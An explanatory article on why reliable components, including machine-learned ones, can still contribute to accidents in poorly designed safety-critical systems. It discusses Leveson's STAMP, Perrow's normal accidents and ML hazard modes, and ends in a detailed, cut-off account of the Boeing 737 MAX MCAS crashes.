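# How reliable AI components contribute to disasters in badly designed safety-critical systems

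## Reliability, safety and what counts as an AI component

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can hurt people or damage property or the environment, such as an aircraft, a nuclear reactor, a car or a hospital ventilator. Many parts of these systems are now programs that choose actions, and some of these programs learned their behaviour from data. A program can do exactly what its designers specified and still contribute to a disaster if the rest of the system feeds it false information or gives it too much control over the machine.

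Suppose a railway installs an automatic barrier where a road crosses the track. A sensor detects trains 800 metres away, and the barrier takes 20 seconds to come down. The engineers chose these figures for trains running at up to 100 kilometres an hour, which need about 29 seconds to reach the road. If the sensor misses a train and a car is hit, the sensor has failed to meet its specification. But if the railway starts running trains at 200 kilometres an hour, they reach the road about 14 seconds after the sensor detects them, before the barrier is down. A collision can then happen even though every part meets its specification, and a more reliable sensor of the same type would not prevent it.

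### The basic terms

A component is a part of a system, such as a sensor, a program or a trained model, that has its own specification. The specification is the written statement of what the component must do and under what conditions.

Reliability is the probability that a system does its required job throughout a stated period and in stated conditions. This paraphrases the European space standard's definition, as given in the glossary of Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the specified function and conditions. Even an excellent figure for the crossing sensor would give the railway no information about fast trains.

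Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, and it is a property of the whole system in its setting. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert committee report from the US National Academies, treats risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates in that context. The same aircraft, for example, has one tolerable risk in airline service and another in military use. Reliability is different from safety, as the safety engineer Nancy Leveson illustrates in a column in *Communications of the ACM*. Firing a gun away from oneself is safe in an empty desert but not in a crowded mall, even though the gun is equally reliable in both places.

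*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013), a set of teaching slides on Leveson's method, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. At the crossing, the hazard is a train close to an open road, which becomes an accident when a car is there too.

A component's operating conditions are the situations for which engineers designed and tested it. The car industry usually calls them the operational design domain. For airliners, the conditions in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, include the normal flight envelope, abnormal and emergency procedures, turbulence, lightning, and conditions inside the aircraft such as vibration, leaking fluids and heat from nearby equipment.

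Some specialists define "failure" more broadly than others. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) say a system fails when it departs from behaviour that its designers specified or that people implicitly expected. By that definition, the crossing as a whole failed in both accidents, since everyone expected the road to be closed when the train came. The FAA calls a mistake in the requirements an "error" and does not count it as a failure, though it may cause one. For a single component, the useful test is the narrow one of whether it met its written specification, because this separates a flaw in the part from a flaw in what engineers asked it to do.

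### Four combinations

A component may or may not meet its specification, and the system around it may or may not be safe. All four combinations occur.

| | System safe | System unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Component meets its specification** | Navigation software flies on the rocket for which engineers wrote it | The same software flies on a different rocket, which explodes |
| **Component breaks its specification** | Equipment on a train fails and the train comes to a halt | A car's pedestrian detector misses a person and the car does not brake |

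A system can be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. Leveson points out that the inertial reference software of the European launcher Ariane 4 was perfectly safe there, but that reusing it in Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of the payload. A system can also be safe when its parts are unreliable. Bloomfield and Rushby call a halted train a safe failure because the operator loses some time and has to take the train out of service, but nobody is hurt. Aircraft design relies heavily on safe failures. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single element may fail on any flight, however improbable that is, and to make sure that the result is not a catastrophe.

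According to the National Academies, the car industry standard ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that operate as intended but encounter situations beyond their capabilities. It complements the older standards for faults.

Real accidents do not always fit in one cell, because components in the same accident can belong in different cells. On the Boeing 737 MAX, a sensor that broke its specification sent false readings to the flight-control software, which did what its own specification required. Bloomfield and Rushby list the 737 MAX among recent system failures, and note that in some of the accidents on their list, a component fault became a catastrophe by setting off a wider failure of the system.

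### From control logic to trained networks

People use the term AI for components built in very different ways. Hand-written control logic is at one end of the range. Mechanical governors regulated early machines, and electronic autopilots and then digital computers came later. Engineers write each rule in a modern flight computer, such as lowering the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Many people would call this automation rather than AI, but the component does the same job of turning measurements into commands.

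Other components consist of a decision table that a computer has calculated. Engineers describe the situations that can arise, the probability that each action leads from one situation to another, and the cost of each outcome. A program then works out the cheapest action in every situation, counting what is likely to happen afterwards:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

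Here *Q* is the expected total cost of taking action *a* in situation *s*, *c* is the immediate cost, and *P* is the probability that situation *s′* comes next. The sum runs over all next situations, and the minimum over the actions available in each. For each situation, the finished table lists the action with the lowest *Q*. Mathematicians call this kind of task a Markov decision problem and its solution a policy. Nobody writes the entries by hand, so some may surprise the engineers who built the model, but an engineer can look up and recompute any entry.

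Learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, are at the far end. Most are neural networks. A training program adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network to reduce a "loss function", a measure of the network's mistakes on the training examples. The National Academies stress that even a network that makes no mistakes on those examples is not guaranteed to handle new inputs correctly. Some learned controllers also solve Markov decision problems, but they have to discover the probabilities and costs by trial and error, whereas the makers of a decision table write them down.

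An ordinary component has a written specification, but the same committee observes in its summary that the specification for a learned component is a set of training examples. Suppose engineers train a network on daylight pictures and it misses a pedestrian at night. This could be called a component failure, since the network was supposed to find pedestrians, or a flaw in the system, since somebody used the network outside its operating conditions. A written limit on those conditions would make the answer easy. Without one, it can be a matter of judgement, because camera and radar data have so many dimensions that it is hard even to define which situations the training examples cover.

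### Why accidents with conventional automation count as evidence

The relevant aviation accidents mostly involve hand-written logic, but they still apply to learned components, which occupy the same position in the system. Leveson describes a loop in which a controller receives measurements from sensors, forms a model of the machine's current state, and sends commands that change that state. In her experience, accidents most often occur when the model does not match the machine, so the controller issues a command suited to a different state. She applies this equally to human and computerised controllers. A false sensor reading misleads both hand-written rules and neural networks, and an exhausted or uninformed pilot is a poor backup for either. Aviation also has better records, since airlines report incidents promptly and official bodies investigate them.

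The main limit of the inference is that learned components are harder to check than conventional software. Engineers can read hand-written logic, trace a command back to the rule that produced it, and check before deployment what the rule will do with a bad input. A trained network has no written rules to examine in this way. According to the National Academies, it is so difficult to understand what large networks extract from their data that their internals cannot be inspected for gaps and errors. A design flaw that a careful reviewer could have found in conventional software may therefore stay hidden in a learned component, and after an accident investigators may be unable to establish whether the component did what its makers wanted.

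Aviation accidents can show how a reliable component contributes to a disaster, but they are a weak guide to what share of future accidents with learned components will be of that kind. Aircraft makers remove most component faults through years of disciplined work, so the accidents that remain tend to come from how the parts are combined. But current learned components are, in Bloomfield and Rushby's judgment, unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure in the systems that contain them.

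### How civil aviation grades failures

Aircraft makers must carry out a system safety assessment. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised the requirements from September 2024, describes this as a structured process to identify the risks in a design and show that it meets safety requirements. The makers list the "failure conditions" that faults or mistakes could cause and grade each by its worst effects on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

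| Grade | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to be relied on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B |
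| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A |

A condition with no effect on safety has no probability limit, and its software falls in level E. The FAA does not ask makers to calculate the probability of minor conditions.

The figure of one in a billion goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in 10 million for all such causes together. Checking that total proved impractical. They therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the ceiling equally among them:

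10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

The number is thus a round allocation, and the FAA applies it only to causes that statistics can describe, such as hardware that wears out, as a supplement to engineering judgement. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. The agency does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by the crew. Leveson wants engineers to stop basing confidence on such estimates at all, because in virtually every accident she has studied, the system's risk assessment had ruled the accident out. Her sample consists of accidents, so it cannot show how many systems with similar assessments never had one. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft that combined them with fail-safe design have been acceptably safe in service. Such estimates do not help with the crossing with the fast trains,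 where there is no failure rate to calculate.

Aviation guards against mistakes in requirements and design through development assurance, the planned work that gives confidence that engineers have found and corrected such mistakes. This work is more rigorous where the possible consequences are more severe. The software levels in the table come from DO-178, an industry standard. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* (2003) summarises an earlier edition, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) advises developers to satisfy every objective for their software's level. Wind River's *What Is DO-178C?*, a software vendor's account of the current edition, lists 71 objectives for level A, 69 for level B and 62 for level C. The levels differ more in how much independent checking they require, since somebody other than the author of the work must verify 30 of the objectives at level A and only 5 at level C.

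Testing alone could not establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of thumb is that after *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is about even. By that rule, the evidence would take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Knowledge of the design greatly reduces the testing needed. If engineers are already 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure support a forecast of about 10*n* more, so 10,000 hours of testing could cover the 100,000 hours that a small new fleet might fly in its first year. Operating experience then supports the forecast for the following year.

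That initial confidence comes from understanding how the system works, which a trained network does not allow. The National Academies compare the best accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with the error rate for safety-critical systems. The first is 97 percent and the second is one in a billion. The comparison is loose because the first figure is per picture and the second is usually per hour, but the gap is wide enough that the committee expects safety to come from the surrounding design, through other sensors, fault detection, or a network that can report when it is unsure.

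Evidence that components contribute to disasters even when they meet their specifications comes from theories of how accidents happen, investigations of particular crashes, field studies of systems in use, and counts across many accidents. Researchers have also proved mathematical results about the software, simulated it, and run experiments on the people who are supposed to take over from it.

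## Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

When machines consisted mainly of valves, relays and wires, engineers could prevent many accidents by fitting stronger parts or adding spares. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) accepts that this worked for simpler systems but argues that it misleads people who build systems full of software, because an accident there can happen when nothing has broken. She concludes that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

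### Reliability without safety, and safety without reliability

One of Leveson's examples of reliable parts in an unsafe system is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that ran on conventional software. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which were normal for legs of that design. The engineers who wrote the landing software had instructions to treat such signals as touchdown, so the program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air, and it crashed. The legs and the software both met their specifications, but the designers of the whole lander had overlooked how they would interact. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, also known as a system accident.

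She extends the argument to organisations with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the timetable and the loading each made reasonable decisions from the information they had, without knowing how their choices affected one another. This example is less clear-cut than the lander, because the crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. But the system's design still mattered a great deal, because the captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light for them, and the open car deck had no dividers to contain the water.

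Human operators are the clearest example of how an unreliable part can keep a system safe. Operators who ignore their procedures are unreliable by definition, but some have prevented accidents this way when the procedure did not suit the situation. According to Leveson, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant happened partly because operators followed the instructions from their training.

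Even a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while releasing poison into the neighbourhood. The plant's mission is to make the product, and protecting the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. Reliability and safety can also conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but at a higher pressure, so the damage may be worse.

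These examples do not show how often safety and reliability come apart, and Leveson agrees that broken parts still cause many accidents.

Leveson's *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems* describes three ways in which a program can be correct and still unsafe. The requirements may call for dangerous behaviour, they may omit something needed for safety, or the program may do something they don't mention. An F-16's computer once raised the landing gear while the plane was on the runway because a test pilot commanded it to, and nobody had required the program to check for weight on the wheels.

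### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control, which may or may not involve a broken part. It starts from a set of safety constraints, such as "the road must be closed whenever a train is near". The controllers that enforce these constraints can be programs or people, and they form a hierarchy in which operators supervise machines, managers supervise operators, and regulators may supervise the company.

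A controller at any level needs a goal and a model of what it controls, and a false model leads to unsuitable commands. A thermostat's model contains little more than the current and desired temperatures, while a model for controlling air traffic needs many variables.

The level crossing illustrates the four kinds of unsafe control that Leveson lists. A controller may give a dangerous command, such as raising the barrier in front of a train, or fail to give a necessary one, such as lowering it. It may act at the wrong time, as with the fast trains. Or it may stop too soon, for instance by raising the barrier after one train has passed when another is close behind. STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, looks for these kinds of unsafe control before a system goes into use.

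A system can be unsafe even when no part is broken. The controller may receive incomplete information, or its rules may fail to account for the delay between a command and its effect. Two controllers may give commands that are each sensible alone but conflict with each other. Leveson also stresses cases where one part of a system changes and the others do not, which the engineering literature calls asynchronous evolution. For example, a railway may speed up its trains without moving its sensors.

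Several of these problems contributed to an explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, in 2014. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses the accident using the Dutch Safety Board's report. The plant had conventional automation. Its operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and warming it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that reacted with the catalyst pellets inside and produced gas. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit, so an automatic protection system closed the route to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. This kept the liquid out of the flare but also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded, although the protective equipment had worked as its designers intended.

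Designers and operators wrongly believed that ethylbenzene could not react with the reactor's catalyst. Earlier tests had supported this, but nobody repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed. Engineers had configured the control program for normal running, so it gave the operators little help with a restart. The operators also had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, and they added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly.

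The operators also ignored alarms, which they considered normal during a restart. An investigator could call this human failure, and Leveson says most reports would stop there. But another crew with the same training and instruments might well have done the same, so replacing the operators would have been a poor fix.

Engineers using STAMP judge risk by how well the controls enforce the safety constraints, not by the probability that parts fail. They can therefore account for causes that have no failure rate, such as a false belief about a catalyst. However, the analysis does not produce a number to compare with a target such as aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

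### Complexity and tight coupling

After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a more pessimistic theory, which Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain and criticise in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. Perrow held that two properties make a system prone to accidents. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others. *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book by the US health agency AHRQ, describes a tightly coupled process as one that must finish within a certain period once it has started. According to the summary, many health care organisations are complex, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled.

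Perrow believed that systems with both properties will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He concluded that people should not build such a system if an accident would be extremely serious. He also distrusted extra safeguards because they add complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an additional safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

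Dulac and colleagues agree that backup parts and protective devices can cause accidents, but object that Perrow considers no other engineering remedy. Designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or loosen the coupling. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct a mistake. Designers also do not need to foresee every cause of an accident, because some protections, such as a ship's lifeboats, are useful whatever the cause.

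This is a good reply to the claim that accidents are inevitable, but much of Perrow's warning still holds. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that organisations choose complex, tightly coupled designs because these often do more and work more efficiently, so Perrow's prediction still applies to organisations unwilling to give up those benefits. Leveson thinks software makes such designs more tempting because it removes the physical limits that used to keep machines fairly simple.

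Perrow uses "system accident" in a slightly different sense from the one above. His accidents begin with failures, often small ones, that combine. According to Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, another summary of the book, they differ from component failure accidents in that the designers did not anticipate the combination. Perrow's system accidents can therefore involve several parts that violated their specifications, whereas no part of the Mars lander did.

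### Drawing the boundary

Bloomfield and Rushby use a definition closer to Leveson's, in which a system failure, as opposed to a component failure, comes from unanticipated interactions among components that are working correctly. They add that components work "correctly" when they meet their requirements, which may themselves be faulty.

In their view, system failures often result from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Engineers include the mechanism, its immediate surroundings and the people who deal with it directly, but overlook the wider organisation. At the crossing, they considered the sensor, the barrier, the road and the trains running at the time, but not the office that might later change the timetable. Bloomfield and Rushby warn in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that people who assess AI can make the same mistake by considering only the "algorithm".

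Bloomfield and Rushby expect this problem to become more important as AI improves, because a program that can handle ordinary language may become involved in much more of an organisation's work than its buyers anticipated. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a learned system for monitoring drug prescriptions and to a face recognition system in criminal justice. Both analyses found previously unrecognised hazards in the surrounding organisations.

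A wider boundary makes the analysis larger, and there is always something else to include. The theory has no rule for where to stop, so engineers have to judge which outside changes are likely enough to matter.

### Accurate outputs that create hazards

Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) examine in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* how a learned component's output can push the system around it into a hazardous state. They compare the output with three limits: how close it must be to the right answer to count as accurate, how much error the requirement permits, and how much error the system can tolerate before it becomes unsafe.

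Suppose a network in a car estimates the distance to the edge of the lane. Its makers might call an estimate accurate if it is within 5 centimetres of the true distance, while the requirement permits an error of 20 centimetres. If a narrow lane leaves the car 10 centimetres to spare, an estimate that is off by 15 centimetres meets the requirement but is dangerous. If there are only 3 centimetres to spare, even an accurate estimate may be dangerous. The largest safe error depends on the road, so the network can exceed it while still meeting its specification.

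Smith and colleagues also distinguish expected output, which resembles what engineers saw when they validated the component, from unexpected output, which appears only in use. Combining the two distinctions gives four "hazard contribution modes". The examples in the table are their illustrations, not records of accidents.

| | Accurate but hazardous | In error and hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane keeper follows markings that road workers have removed | Errors from sensors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car leaves its lane |
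| **Unexpected** | A drone avoiding a collision turns left when the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background |

In the lane-keeping example, the training data did not include temporary or removed markings. During roadworks, traces of an old line may still be visible. The network measures the distance to the trace accurately, but the old line no longer marks the edge of a lane, so a car that steers by it may enter the neighbouring lane. More accurate measurements would only make the car follow the wrong line more closely.

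The collision avoider, a component in an unmanned aircraft, was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a program receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. Here, an "accurate" action is the one that earns the highest reward. Turning left often avoids a collision, so the component has learned to do it in some situations. But when two aircraft suddenly meet head-on at short range, the rules of the air require both to turn right. If the drone turns left and the other pilot follows the rules, both aircraft move to the same side, because they face each other, and may collide. The left turn might have been safe if the other aircraft had flown straight on.

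If engineers know about a dangerous condition, such as removed markings, they can add it to the training data or penalise the network for handling it badly. For unexpected output, Smith and colleagues rely more on mechanisms that detect a dangerous output during operation and disengage the component. Their analysis excludes interactions with other components, although the head-on encounter is dangerous because of how the two aircraft interact. Their scheme is therefore useful for examining one component, but it cannot replace an analysis of the whole system.

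### How much a better component helps

The practical importance of all this depends on how often each kind of hazard occurs. Suppose a component handles a million encounters and breaks its specification once in 100,000, creating a hazard each time. Suppose also that once in 1,000 encounters, the action that the specification calls for is itself hazardous. The expected numbers of hazardous events are then:

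Component breaks its specification: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

Component meets its specification: 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1,000 (very nearly, since the 10 encounters above are not among them)

If a system has 1,010 hazardous events, 10 caused by a component failing and 1,000 by the component correctly following its specification, making the component ten times more reliable would remove 9 events, or slightly less than 1 percent of the total. Rewriting the specification so that the actions it requires are hazardous half as often would remove about 500.

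In general, let *p* be the rate at which the component breaks its specification and *q* the rate at which the specified action is hazardous. When both are small, making the component *k* times more reliable removes approximately this share of the hazardous events:

(1 − 1/*k*) × *p* / (*p* + *q*)

Even a perfect component cannot remove more than *p* / (*p* + *q*), which is about 1 percent in the example.

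With other figures, the component causes most of the hazardous events. Suppose a network breaks its specification once in 100 encounters, and the specified action is hazardous only once in 100,000. In a million encounters, the network's mistakes cause 10,000 hazardous events and the specification causes about 10. A tenfold improvement in the network removes 9,000 of these 10,010 events, or about 90 percent. Many current learned components may be closer to this example if, as Bloomfield and Rushby believe, such components are still a significant source of component failures.

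Improving the component also changes what is worth doing next. After three tenfold improvements, the network in the second example would break its specification once in 100,000 encounters and cause about as many hazardous events as the specification itself does. Improving the network further could then prevent at most about half of the remaining hazardous events.

These calculations treat both rates as fixed, but *q* depends on the setting. When the railway starts running only fast trains, the sensor is as reliable as before, but the share of trains for which its specified behaviour is hazardous rises from zero to one. An estimate of *q* from one setting may therefore be useless in another. The calculations also count hazards, only some of which become accidents.

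### Is a missing requirement just a component failure?

A sceptic could say that the distinction is only a matter of wording, because any system accident can be redescribed as a component failing to meet an unwritten requirement. For example, everyone would have agreed that the Mars lander's software must not shut down the engines in mid-air, and the software broke that requirement even though nobody had written it down.

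The field's own definitions lend some support to the view that a bad interaction between parts can be a component failure. Bloomfield and Rushby use a broad definition of failure that covers unwritten expectations too, and Leveson allows that the requirements behind a failure may be "either specified or assumed". *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an online commentary on Perrow's book, treats the interface between two parts as a part itself, so even a bad interaction can be the fault of a component.

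The objection is correct about the wording, but the redescription is much easier after an accident than before it, because engineers cannot test software against a requirement nobody has thought of. More tests against the written specification would have made the lander's software look more reliable without revealing the problem.

Anyone who redescribes such an accident as a component failure also has to choose a part to blame, and there are usually several candidates. Engineers could have programmed the lander to ignore signals from its legs at high altitude, or redesigned the legs. The railway could move its sensor, install a faster barrier or slow its trains. Anyone who calls the crossing accident a sensor failure is likely to look only at the sensor, even if slowing the trains would be cheaper.

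In aircraft development, Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish verification, which checks that a design and its program satisfy the safety requirements, from validation, which checks that those requirements deal with all the hazards. They attribute modern aircraft accidents to inadequate validation. More thorough verification cannot supply a missing requirement. To decide what work to do, engineers can ask whether more checking against the existing specification would have exposed the problem. If so, they should improve the component or its testing. If not, they need to re-examine what they asked the component to do and the system around it.

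This distinction is harder to make for learned components, as with the pedestrian missed at night. One reason, according to Smith and colleagues, is that people often use machine learning because they cannot write a full specification. The lane keeper is accurate if its task is to measure the distance to a painted line, but wrong if its task is to find the current lane. Engineers would probably correct it by adding pictures of roadworks to the training data, which looks like an ordinary improvement to a component. But somebody first has to realise that removed markings are a hazard, because millions more pictures of ordinary roads would not help.

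According to STAMP, every accident happens because a controller did not enforce a safety constraint or because something did not follow an appropriate command. This covers every possible accident, which makes the model a good checklist for investigators but also means that no accident could prove it wrong. Experiments are needed to find out whether engineers who use it find more design flaws before deployment. Supporting Leveson's claim that system accidents are becoming more common requires a count of accidents, as does estimating *p* and *q* for a real system.

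## Flight-control accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. DW puts the death toll at 346. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. MCAS used conventional automation, not machine learning. So did the Airbus computers on Air France 447, on Qantas 72, and on the JetBlue flight that led Airbus to order changes to its A320 fleet in November 2025.

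### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG. Early in the design work, Boeing found that the new engines and their housings would probably make the control column feel too light when a pilot raised the nose steeply. Safety rules do not allow the column to become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also kept the MAX so similar to the NG that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

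MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) exceeded a threshold. MCAS tilted the stabiliser back once the angle had fallen. Pilots could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which move the same stabiliser. But five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could act again if the measured angle was still too high. The designers expected the pilots to have fully reversed the previous movement by then.

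On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back.

The MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight-control computers. Each computer read only the sensor on its own side, and one computer controlled MCAS on any given flight. How MCAS should have used both sensors depends on its purpose. DW calls it an anti-stall system, but Bergstra and Burgess (2020), in *Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm*, find it very plausible that it was only a handling aid. Working as outsiders from public information, they argue that an anti-stall system would naturally act when either sensor reads too high, because missing a real stall is the greater danger, whereas a handling aid might act only when both agree, because a false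 activation is worse than a missed one.

The difference is large. Let *p* be the probability that a sensor reads falsely high on a flight, and suppose that the two sensors fail independently. The probability of a false activation is then:

Either sensor is enough: 2*p* − *p*²

Both sensors must agree: *p*²

If *p* is one in 100,000, these come to about one in 50,000 and one in 10 billion.

### A sensor that read 21 degrees too high

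The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had flown for only 895 hours. In its last days, the captain's speed and altitude displays failed repeatedly because the left angle-of-attack sensor became unreliable in the cold. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor with a repaired unit that always read about 21 degrees too high.

KNKT concluded that the repair company, Xtra Aerospace, had most likely miscalibrated the sensor in 2017. The company used a different test instrument from the one in the maker's manual and had no written instructions for it. With one switch in the wrong position, the instrument would introduce the error and hide it in the final test. Later tests by Boeing and US investigators showed that the check after installation should still have revealed the problem. The engineer in Denpasar reported a satisfactory result but recorded no values, and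 photographs offered as evidence showed another aircraft. KNKT could not determine whether anyone had done the check properly.

On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS activated 12 times before the crew found a remedy, which took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, adjusted the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and continued to their destination. The captain reported that the speed and altitude displays had disagreed but did not mention the false stall warning or the cutout switches, so the engineers in Jakarta did not know what to look for.

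### Lion Air 610

The aircraft left Jakarta the next morning with 189 people on board. As its nose lifted, the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the control column to warn of a stall, started on the captain's side. It continued for most of the flight, while messages warned that the captain's and first officer's instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. About two minutes after takeoff, the flaps finished retracting and the stabiliser began automatically moving to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on the column within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until the movement ended, 10 seconds after it began.

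The crew extended the flaps and later retracted them. Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated more than 20 times. The captain trimmed the nose back up after each activation and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer searched for and read the checklist for unreliable airspeed, but only the checklist for a runaway stabiliser tells pilots to use the cutout switches. The captain did not tell him how much trimming the aircraft needed.

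About ten minutes after takeoff, the captain handed over control. MCAS then ran for eight seconds and moved the stabiliser from 5.4 to 3.4 on the cockpit scale, where 0 is fully nose-down. The first officer responded with one second of trim. MCAS activated three more times, with only short responses in between, and moved the stabiliser to 0.3. By then the first officer was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, although the rules are written on the assumption that a pilot never needs more than 75. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

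Small shortfalls in trimming add up quickly. If MCAS moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot restores *r* degrees, then after *n* rounds the stabiliser is this much further nose-down:

*n* × (2.5 − *r*)

A pilot who restores 1.5 degrees each time loses a net 5 degrees over five rounds. The captain had kept the aircraft under control by holding the cockpit scale, on which one unit is one degree, above about 5.

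According to KNKT, the pilots could have recovered by trimming fully after each activation, using the cutout switches, or leaving the trim switches alone, since their own trimming reset MCAS. A pilot who trimmed a little each time was therefore worse off than one who did not trim at all.

### Ethiopian 302

JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reports that on 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for a runaway stabiliser to the MAX's flight manual. The order left MCAS and its single sensor unchanged.

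Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, and its left sensor soon gave a false high reading. After MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used the cutout switches. But the stabiliser was so far out of position and the aircraft so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. They restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

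The crew made recovery harder by cutting power to the trim motor before they had trimmed the nose fully back up, and by leaving the engines at takeoff thrust. But they had found the procedure that Boeing and the FAA were relying on, and it did not prevent the crash.

### Why Boeing graded the hazard "major"

The sensor on the Lion Air aircraft did not meet its specification, but MCAS apparently met its own, which called for nose-down trim, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees, whenever the measured angle was too high. KNKT criticized the design and certification of MCAS, not its coding, and Bergstra and Burgess note that the programmers may have implemented the requirements perfectly. The design was at fault because it let one sensor move the tail repeatedly. KNKT did not attribute the crash to the design alone, however, and Molloy (2019) reports in *Lion Air Flight 610* that it listed nine contributing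 factors.

Boeing first assessed the danger of an unwanted nose-down movement in late 2012, when MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Pilots experienced the movement in a simulator and recovered from it. Boeing graded the condition "major", which allows it to occur once in 100,000 flight hours.

The test reproduced the movement without simulating a cause. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column become heavy, but they did not get the stick shaker or the warning of disagreeing instruments that a false sensor reading would have produced. Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, need no exceptional skill, promptly trim away the force on the column, and follow memorised procedures if necessary. Following FAA guidance, it expected them to respond within three seconds.

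In March 2016 Boeing increased the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further at those speeds. The stabiliser can physically move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations could take it to the stop. Boeing reviewed the hazard and kept the grade, partly because it considered the high-speed case worse and the limit at high speeds had hardly changed. KNKT reports in one passage that pilots tried the new limit in a simulator and rated the result minor, but in another passage and a formal finding it reports that no simulation reached 2.5 degrees.

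The larger limit made the pilots' reaction time much more important. MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.81 degrees in three seconds, or 0.27 degrees a second:

0.6 ÷ 0.27 = 2.2 seconds to reach the original limit

2.5 ÷ 0.27 = 9.3 seconds to reach the new limit

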